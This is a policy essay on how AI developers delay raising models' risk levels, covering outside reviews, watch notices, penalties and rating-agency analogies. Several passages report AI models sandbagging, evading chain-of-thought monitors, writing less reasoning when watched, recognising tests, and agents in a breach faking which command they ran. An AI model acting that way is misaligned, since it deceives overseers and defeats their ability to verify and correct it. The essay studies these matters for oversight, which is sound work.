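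Karnofsky was writing about two thresholds: substantial help to a state's weapons program, and AI R&D-5. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross them within two years. The safeguards would have had to withstand state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to build them in that time without a pause, perhaps of several years, or something almost as drastic.

He remembers ASL-3 differently, as having an ambitious but achievable target for resisting attempts to get around the filters, which got busy people in many departments to work on the same problem. By his account, Anthropic did more safety work when it could reach a level with effort, but a level that would have stopped the company distorted its judgment. He took part in the assessments, and his account is close to what the theory predicts for a cliff.

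Karnofsky's account of the pressure is fairly credible, since employees seldom say in public that their company's risk assessments were under strain. But he was also defending a policy he had designed, and the pressure was one of his main arguments for that policy, so he had a reason to emphasize it. Williams and Freund list the same bad incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite, but they don't corroborate his account, because they are reporting the reasoning of Anthropic and of Karnofsky himself.

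Karnofsky's assurance that nobody made an unreasonable call is weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of their own bias. He also describes a wide gray zone in which a developer can't make a good case that the risk is low or a convincing case that it is high. Almost any call in that zone is reasonable, so a company could choose the convenient answer every time without making a call he would object to. The bias in the German banks' estimates was just as hard to see in any single case.

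He also gives no example of a decision that the pressure changed. The SEC's examiners, by contrast, identified particular downgrades that an agency had delayed. His account does not cover the finding on Opus 4.6, which concerned AI R&D-4, a threshold with lighter consequences than the two he names. His account is good evidence that one developer felt pressure at its most burdensome levels, but it does little to show whether any model ended up at the wrong level.

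Karnofsky used the experience to argue for separating risk assessment from automatic consequences. He also wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's delays over Astra six months later do not clearly prove him wrong, because the Hugging Face breach was another reason for them.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

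OpenAI reorganized the people who assess its models in the same summer as the breach. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. The Financial Times reported that, at the end of that month, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

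TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) first presented the Financial Times report as fact, then added a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson on August 18: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

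Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, has moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The two sides disagree mostly about whether a team spread out in this way still exists.

TNW gives arguments for and against the arrangement. Dividing the work by subject may leave no single team that sees all of a model's risks, and assessors who work alongside product developers may find it harder to deliver bad news. But these assessors will know the models better, and a separate team's warnings are easier to ignore. If one executive answers for both research and safety, as Chen reported, that person also has to weigh a higher risk level against the delay it would cause, though the chief executive already had to do that under OpenAI's framework.

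It is not publicly known who decided to warn about Astra in August, or whether the reorganization affected the decision. Since then OpenAI has announced two upgrades, so there is no sign yet that the reorganization has made it slower. But the Astra warning came only about a week after the reported break-up, so much of the preparation for it may have been done beforehand.

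## What outside testers and reviewers can verify

Outsiders can check a company's test results, its judgment that a model is below a threshold, its safeguards, and whether it followed its own procedure. The threshold judgment matters most for the declaration lag, but it is the hardest to check, and outsiders have only recently begun to try.

### Test results

Some governments have their own testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release and studied how well people could monitor the model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the system card, OpenAI published AISI's estimate that Astra could, without writing down any reasoning, solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6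 Sol was under four minutes. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of trials, compared with 48% for Sol.

AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring. It ran out of time to test the model on longer tasks, so it did not say whether Astra could evade monitoring in practice. OpenAI has no risk level for this ability, and the finding could not have raised Astra's level directly, but it affects how far anyone can trust the tests that set the level.

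SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of Astra before release, including one that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, close to the 56% that OpenAI had reported using questions from SecureBio, though the two organizations treated refusals differently.

The outside results for cybersecurity agreed less well with OpenAI's own. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none succeeded against a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A developer that wanted to keep Astra at High could have cited this result, but OpenAI relied on its own experts' more worrying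 evidence about the browser and the operating system.

Outside tests are better at showing that a risk level is too low than at confirming that a low level is right. If testers find a dangerous ability, the result is hard to dispute, but if they find nothing, they may just have had less time or weaker tools than the company did.

### Whether a model is below a threshold

METR, which also studied the Hugging Face breach, has examined this kind of judgment most closely. It started with a pilot for a possible accountability system, in which Anthropic (2025) asked METR to review the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out in October, five months after the model's release. Little depended on the review, because Anthropic had already found that Opus 4 was below the relevant research threshold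 and the company's policy did not require the report.

The decision was closer for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that it could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50%.

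METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes this survey. An employee who saw a 45% chance that the model had met the threshold would have given the same answer as one who saw a 1% chance. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, the result would have looked unanimous, even though a 45% chance does not rule out that the model had met the threshold. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic was using it to decide whether the model needed a higher level, and one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see."

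Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely." Anthropic contacted those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR (2026) pointed out in the original version of its review that one of them had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of the review to reflect the correction.

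METR thought that contacting these employees could have biased the result, but it saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard. The larger problem may be that Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers were alarming. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, but nobody asked them. Even if a company does this in good faith and each correction is right, the final count of alarming answers will tend to be too low. The theory would predict this kind of bias when a higher risk level is burdensome, and outsiders could not have seen it from the published result alone.

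METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic did not have those months of public use to draon when it made its decision in February. METR's agreement in May is therefore good evidence that the model was below the threshold, but weak evidence that Anthropic had sufficient grounds for saying so at the time.

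METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) reached a similar conclusion. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks. It objected that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, and that this evidence again came mostly from a small staff survey. It was also unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide bad intentions from its testers.

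None of these reviews changed a model's risk level. METR disputed Anthropic's evidence but not the level itself. The specialists who thought the models in the Hugging Face breach were Critical disputed the models' assigned level, but they had to work from public information.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later saw much more of the evidence about that breach. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they examined about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine researchers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They could not run the research model that had led the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

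The outside reviewers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing. The models' risk level was not among these questions, and the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the damage to security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike also helped to validate its main findings. But as far as these documents show, no outsider with inside access had the job of deciding whether High was the right risk level.

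### Whether the safeguards work

Outsiders have a clearer task when they test safeguards, because getting past one is a definite result that the company can reproduce. Before Astra's release, four private organizations tried to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with things it should refuse. OpenAI gave them more information than an ordinary user would have, including which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock banned help without making the model much less capable.

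OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company says it took steps to block them. Its testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal rules for the safeguards, and one part of the work used about 200,000 GPU hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may not have judged its own findings by the same criteria, but it suggests that the outside testers' clean result depended partly on what they could see.

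SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 83% of the biology requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66% for Sol. Some of the answers Astra did give would be much less useful to an attacker than others. Astra also refused about 5% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

These tests cover customers' use of a model, but research automation and sabotage are mainly risks inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. METR tested internal models, with access to their chains of thought, and read private evidence about how the companies oversee them. The study did not assign risk levels, but a similar one could show whether two companies had put equally capable models at different levels.

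### Whether the company followed its procedure

Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, but does not judge whether its conclusions were right. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

A compliance review could discover a late round of tests, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in 2024. It would be much less likely to catch a company that met every deadline and reached a convenient conclusion each time. Anthropic could pass such a review despite the problems METR found in the company's survey, because its policy set no rules for surveys.

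Reviewers without inside access can compare a company's actions with its published rules, as the Midas Project did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI's critics could not examine the company's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A reviewer with access to that evidence could have said how strong it was.

### Anthropic's terms for outside review

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted." A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has reached the threshold for automating research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly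 redacted.

This trigger does little to guard against a late upgrade. A review is required only after Anthropic concludes that a model has reached the research threshold, so a model it wrongly keeps below the threshold never requires one. Williams and Freund also criticize the conditions as narrow and say that, for now, Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework."

The terms are much stronger once a review begins. Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board and the Trust. The reviewing organization, the people who do the work and everyone above them in the organization cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also cannot have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic says reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. Reviewers see the report without redactions, except those required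 by law or by the company's legal rights. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report, so the review comes too late to inform their decision, though it can still embarrass the company. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing reviews before the report reaches the board and the Trust. Thirty days may also be too short, since METR took 52 days to deliver its finished reviews after receiving Anthropic's supporting documents on automated research on March 6, 2026.

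Anthropic widened these terms in version 3.2, released in April 2026. The Trust can now request a review even if the narrow trigger has not been met. It can also approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report and thinks it should request one next time.

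In August, a reviewer could have examined Anthropic's May revision of its threshold for new kinds of weapons. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains, the threshold used to apply to models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

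These models may therefore have been at or near the old threshold, and the new wording may have kept them below the current one. That isn't certain, because the old threshold also required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording reasonably describes the main danger but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help. An independent biologist with access to the test results could check the models against both definitions.

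### Abilities that tests fail to bring out

A test can also miss one of a model's abilities if the tester gives the model poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Researchers call this under-elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

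The number of attempts can greatly affect what a test finds. In Irregular's tests of long cyberattacks, Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying. A tester with time for only one attempt at each scenario would probably have seen about six successes.

An outside tester with a few days of access and a modest budget might never have seen Astra break into the browser. AISI planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning in its cyber tests, but the system it tested through failed to supply up to 80% of them on long tasks.

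A model might also hide an ability deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with almost all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

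A drop of that size could affect a risk level. It would have taken Astra's raw score on finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures from 48% to about 32%, below OpenAI's cutoff of 36%. But OpenAI had told the model to underperform, so the experiment shows only that Astra can hide its abilities when told to.

Models can also behave differently if they recognize a test. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably tell that many of Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, which made its good behavior in them less reassuring. In one of OpenAI's experiments, Astra wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor would read it, and some of its attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack. Outsiders who see only the reasoning, or only a summary of it, can therefore verify much less than those who see everything.

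Even complete records may be unreliable. During the Hugging Face breach, agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. These were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. Many transcripts were also too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

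Giving outside testers more access would reduce some of these problems, but it is also risky because the most informative tests often use a model without its usual protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new requests the company made to organizations that test its unreleased models, following incidents in outside parties' test environments.

### Reviewers who depend on access

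The reviewers also need the companies' goodwill. METR's standard policy is not to take payment from a company for an independent assessment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it can't do this work without the companies' permission, and its investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models during their six days at the company.

The terms on which they could publish have varied.

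| Outside work | When | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, SecureBio and Irregular on Astra | Before release | OpenAI included their findings in its system card |
| METR on Opus 4.6 and automated research | After release | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, and did neither |
| METR on AI agents at four companies | Not tied to a release | Companies decided which private evidence METR could disclose |
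| Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face breach | After the attack | OpenAI could redact information that was not public, and did so |

Anthropic's veto was the broadest of these powers. METR accepted it because the process was still a pilot, and METR says it wants to limit companies to redactions in future. In the study of four companies, participants had no editorial control over the report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement.

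OpenAI could redact only private information from the breach report, and the investigators said publicly whether anything important was missing. For example, they marked where OpenAI had removed details of how it trained and used the research model. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove what it didn't like and refuse to work with the investigators again. The first complaint is overstated given the limits on redaction, but the investigators did change some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft.

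The complaint about future access is harder to answer. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey shows that a reviewer who depends on a company for future access can still be blunt. But readers of a published review can't tell which questions the reviewer decided not to press, and in the breach investigation OpenAI had to agree to the questions in advance. The four organizations that tested Astra's safeguards had worked with OpenAI over several launches. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because they know its systems well, but they also have more to lose than a randomly assigned auditor would if OpenAI stopped giving them access.

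Anthropic says it can't promise broader reviews yet because no well-established organizations exist to do them. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organizations, for instance by committing to use them, which would assure new reviewers of demand. Having more reviewers would make it easier for a company to replace one that had become too friendly or, if the company makes the choice, one that had been too critical.

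## Rules that would make a change of level credible

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in its prospectus for investors that it had met its threshold for automating research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared this version of the prospectus with two earlier ones. On October 26, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2, it added that it had made this mistake before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

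Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on any model it had tested. A day earlier, it had published its judgment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Its policy allows both conclusions because the threshold covers a doubling in the pace of progress that the company observes or expects.

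METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined evidence up to July, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just short of the required doubling. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

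If they had crossed by July 15, the declaration lag was at least 118 days. If they hadn't, Anthropic may have announced on time or even early. Other rules could have produced a different date from the same evidence.

### A "cannot rule out" standard with a deadline

A regulator, or the developer itself, could combine the "cannot rule out" standard with a deadline of perhaps 30 days for the final decision. The developer would apply the most urgent safeguards at once, and if it missed the deadline, the higher level would remain in effect.

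In the earlier worked example, a rule requiring the developer to act at a probability of 10% would move the expensive upgrade from month 15 to month 1, regardless of how much the pause cost.

OpenAI came close to this design with Astra, when it tightened its controls immediately and reached a final decision 25 days later. Anthropic used a weaker standard for automated research. In August it concluded that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its private figures implied 1.97, so it could hardly have ruled the threshold out. The stricter standard would probably have led it to upgrade in August, almost three months earlier.

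A deadline is only useful if the developer can't choose when it starts. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has analyzed publicly. But a company that takes three months to make that determination can still meet the deadline. A better starting point would be an event that the developer can't easily reinterpret, such as a test score above a cutoff set in advance.

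A developer can also claim to have ruled out a capability on weak evidence, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey showed. The standard determines the level, but someone outside the company still has to check whether the developer has met it. The standard will also put some harmless models at the higher level. Developers can limit the confusion by stating whether they have found a capability or only failed to rule it out, as OpenAI did with Astra.

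### A public watch status

An AI developer could put a named model on watch, as rating agencies do with borrowers. It would publish the threshold in question, the evidence that raised the doubt, the temporary safeguards and a deadline for its decision. OpenAI's August notice about Astra contained most of this but gave no deadline. Anthropic's phrase "may imminently meet" was also a kind of watch notice, but it appeared in a prospectus, where few people would look for one.

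Such a notice costs a developer less than raising a level, so the developer should issue it sooner. The large rating agencies likewise changed outlooks more readily than ratings. In the worked example, the developer would issue a notice in month 1 if it cost $50 million.

A watch notice is also easy to abuse because it places little burden on the developer. With no obligations attached, a developer can leave a model on watch for a year and cite the notice whenever someone accuses it of delay. But if the notice requires every safeguard of the higher level, the developer has as much reason to postpone it as to postpone the upgrade. The temporary safeguards should therefore be quick to apply and easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring and a hold on wider release. The notice should also expire after, say, three months, when the model would move to the higher level unless the developer had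 published evidence that it belonged below.

Developers could also warn about their future models in general, as OpenAI did in 2025, and repeat the warning every year without committing to anything.

A watch notice gives outsiders a date from which to measure the declaration lag, though it is not a check on whether the level is right. Outsiders lack such a date for nearly every upgrade so far.

### Smaller steps in place of a cliff

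A developer has less reason to delay raising a model's risk level if the higher level adds fewer requirements at once. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may add earlier, more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with milder versions of the same safeguards.

Smaller steps help most when the early ones provide a lot of protection cheaply. Suppose the developer in the worked example can divide its $400 million upgrade into two steps. The first, monitoring and restricted access, costs $50 million and removes half of its possible $500 million loss. The developer takes this step when the probability reaches 20%, in month 3, because 20% of $250 million is $50 million. The second, a pause, costs the remaining $350 million and removes the other $250 million. The developer never takes this step because it costs more than it could save.

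Splitting the upgrade in two therefore brings half the protection forward by a year, but the developer no longer has a selfish reason to provide the other half. A rule could address this by setting a date for the second step when the developer takes the first.

Smaller steps between levels won't remove the bias toward underestimating risk either. The German banks underestimated risk although their capital requirements rose smoothly. A developer with many small steps might underestimate it slightly in many decisions instead of badly in one. That would probably do less harm but be harder to detect.

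### Separating the assessment from its consequences

Anthropic's current policy goes further than smaller steps would, because since version 3.0 an alarming assessment no longer commits the company to pause, except in two situations involving competitors. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

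Karnofsky's main argument for this was that it makes assessments more honest. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's old promise to pause had an exception that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. A company that wanted to use the exception would have had a reason to argue that its own models made little difference, even if they made a large one.

But Williams and Freund also object that an honest report may achieve very little. A pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic considered the risks serious and might have prompted others to act. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptably high and still defends releasing the model, the report "will not trigger the same reaction." They worry about this less than some critics do because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

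So far, Anthropic seems to have become more candid. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of the Risk Reports, wrote in August that they contained alarming information the company did not have to disclose, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. The November decision is stronger evidence, because a company that had to pause on reaching the threshold would have been unlikely to announce, based on a forecast, that it had reached it.

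Legal liability may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose the decision as much as the new policy did. The announcement came in a prospectus, and investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of one. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The objection that a report forces nothing also has some support. Anthropic already had plans for this threshold, but when it announced that it had met the threshold, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications." Later that month, Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, with the stated aim of improving security and alignment. The threshold alone did not require this delay, so Anthropic could choose its length and could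 have chosen not to delay at all.

Williams and Freund suggest some intermediate consequences that would burden Anthropic relatively little. Anthropic could require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, or commit a minimum amount of staff or money to its safety goals. A developer would have little reason to hide a capability just to avoid a board vote, and the vote would make it harder for the company to ignore its own finding.

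Governments could also decide the consequences of a higher risk level, but this might recreate the incentive to delay raising it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists possible powers for a government agency, including fines and a ban on releasing further models. One possible ground for using them is a finding of significant catastrophic risk in a risk assessment, an independent evaluation or both. If the developer's own assessment were enough, an honest company would give the agency grounds to punish it, while a less honest one would escape. The agency would do better to act on the independent evaluation and treat the developer's admission as a reason for leniency.

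Separating the two therefore makes it easier for a developer to announce a higher level, but doesn't check that the level is right.

### Reviewers whom the developer does not choose

Anthropic has proposed a system for AI much like the one that made Gujarat's auditors more accurate. In the same framework, it warns of "evaluator shopping," in which a developer looks for the least demanding and most lenient evaluator. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Evaluators might need a license, and their staff might have to wait before taking a job with a developer.

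American regulators have considered a similar system for credit ratings. The SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014) notes that Congress asked for a study of whether someone other than the issuer could assign agencies to rate structured finance products. The SEC's staff published it in December 2012, but the SEC did not adopt such a system, so the best evidence for assigned reviewers still comes from factories.

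Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle to independent review of AI than money. METR does not take payment from companies for its assessments, and in October 2026 it had extensive access to Anthropic's private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers can't check much of its reasoning.

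Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Under the review's terms, Anthropic could have vetoed it. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

A reviewer chosen by a regulator would need pay that is independent of the developer and the right to publish its own view of the model's risk level. Someone other than the developer would have to settle disputes about redactions. A developer could still fairly object that any reviewer with full access might leak commercial secrets or a dangerous method.

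The review also has to come early enough to affect the decision. METR's review of automated research came out 83 days after Anthropic's August report and five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Anthropic could redact the review, so it presumably saw a draft and may have taken it into account. But the company added its warning to the prospectus before METR published, so the dates don't show which influenced the other.

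Amodei favors placing evaluators inside companies and giving them access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to do this. Evaluators who see test results as they arrive could notice a delay while it is happening, rather than months later from a finished report. But evaluators who work beside the developer's staff every day may come to share their view of what is reasonable. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce this risk.

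Of the six designs, assigned review is the most direct check on the level, provided the reviewer is asked to judge the level itself and not just whether the company followed its procedures.

### Look-back reviews and published records

Under the SEC's 2014 rules, an American credit rating agency must review a rating if an employee who worked on it leaves for a job with the rated company. If the agency finds that this conflict of interest influenced the rating, it must promptly revise the rating or reaffirm it with an explanation. If it has done neither within 15 days, it must place the rating on watch and disclose the reason.

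The rule combines a review with a deadline and a public warning, but it applies only when an analyst leaves to work for a client. It doesn't address the conflict of interest that arises because the agency wants to keep the client's fees.

The SEC also requires agencies to publish histories of their ratings, including the date of each change. Studies of whether agencies act late depend on such histories. An equivalent for AI would list, for each model and threshold:

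- when a test first suggested that the model might have crossed
- when the company made its decision, and when it announced it
- how the company worded the threshold at the time
- what later tests showed about the same model.

The wording matters because a threshold can change shortly before a developer applies it. On July 8, 2026, Anthropic revised its research threshold again, clarifying that it would not count cases in which AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. Anthropic's reason was that steady progress need not lead to further acceleration. Its August report covers the situation as of July 15, a week after the revision.

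Anthropic already publishes part of such a record. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including changes to two thresholds. The policy also requires each report to discuss changes in safeguards, missed goals, and whether some earlier decisions to use models internally still look reasonable. It does not specifically require Anthropic to reconsider earlier findings that a model was below a threshold.

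A look-back can reveal that a company judged risk on the assumption that a safeguard was working when it wasn't. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the filters that are supposed to block dangerous requests. The assessment stayed at "low" or below.

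A look-back can check the level itself, but too late to prevent harm in the meantime. It can also be unfair, because testers get better at bringing out a model's abilities, and some levels that were reasonable at launch will look too low a year later. A reviewer should therefore judge the decision by what the developer knew, or could have learned with ordinary effort, at the time. Developers might respond by keeping fewer written records of their doubts, so the rule would also have to specify which tests they must run and which records they must keep.

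### What the law requires

Several laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but they leave most decisions about thresholds to the companies. This is unsurprising, since the companies' voluntary frameworks helped shape these laws, as Williams and Freund note.

| Law | Main duties | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Adherence to the framework, and honesty about it |
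| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Mainly adherence |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Mainly adherence, with an outside auditor |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | Mainly adherence, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself |

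The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how little California's law requires. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the law basically lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as the company follows the plan and is honest about it. If OpenAI had written a weaker rule, the Midas Project would have had no case, even though the model would have been just as capable. The state's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

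A duty to follow one's own framework can therefore discourage developers from writing precise rules. The duty may also apply to a different document from the one that sets the risk levels. Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for a similar purpose. If the legal document describes thresholds only loosely, a company could fail to apply a threshold in its voluntary policy without clearly breaking the law.

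*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Audits could expose missing tests or late reports, but they will do less about delays in raising a model's risk level unless auditors can also question the company's judgment that the model is below a threshold.

The European rules come somewhat closer to checking the level. Companies that sign the Code of Practice still define their own risk tiers, but they must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier their models have reached so far, which gives officials a date to ask about. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also demand information, arrange its own evaluation of a model and require the company to reduce a serious risk. These powers are useful only if the Commission has staff who can use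 them before the model is obsolete.

### How large a penalty would have to be

The worked example roughly shows how penalties would affect a developer that considers only its own interests. Such a developer upgrades once p × L reaches C, where p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, L is the developer's own possible loss, and C is the cost of upgrading.

An expected penalty of $500 million for a level that is too low raises L from $500 million to $1 billion, which moves the $400 million upgrade from month 15 to month 7. Halving the upgrade's cost, C, has the same effect, because the timing depends only on the ratio of C to L.

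| Change to the example | L | C | Acts when p reaches | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $400 million | 80% | 15 |
| Expected penalty of $500 million | $1 billion | $400 million | 40% | 7 |
| Cost halved | $500 million | $200 million | 40% | 7 |
| Both | $1 billion | $200 million | 20% | 3 |
| Expected penalty of $500 million, but testing at half the pace | $1 billion | $400 million | 40% | 14 |

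An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the developer has to pay it. If that chance is one in ten, an expected penalty of $500 million requires a fine of $5 billion. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation in New York at $1 million. Even if the developer were certain to pay this, it would raise the level at 79.8% instead of 80%, still in month 15. Bringing the upgrade forward by one month would require an expected penalty of about $33 million.

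The EU AI Act allows far larger fines, up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, so a one-in-three chance of paying it would make the expected fine $500 million, the amount in the example.

The last row of the table shows that a developer can get around the penalty by testing more slowly. If it tests at half the pace, the upgrade moves back to month 14, and nearly all the benefit of the penalty disappears. The rules therefore have to require developers to look for evidence as well as penalize them for ignoring it.

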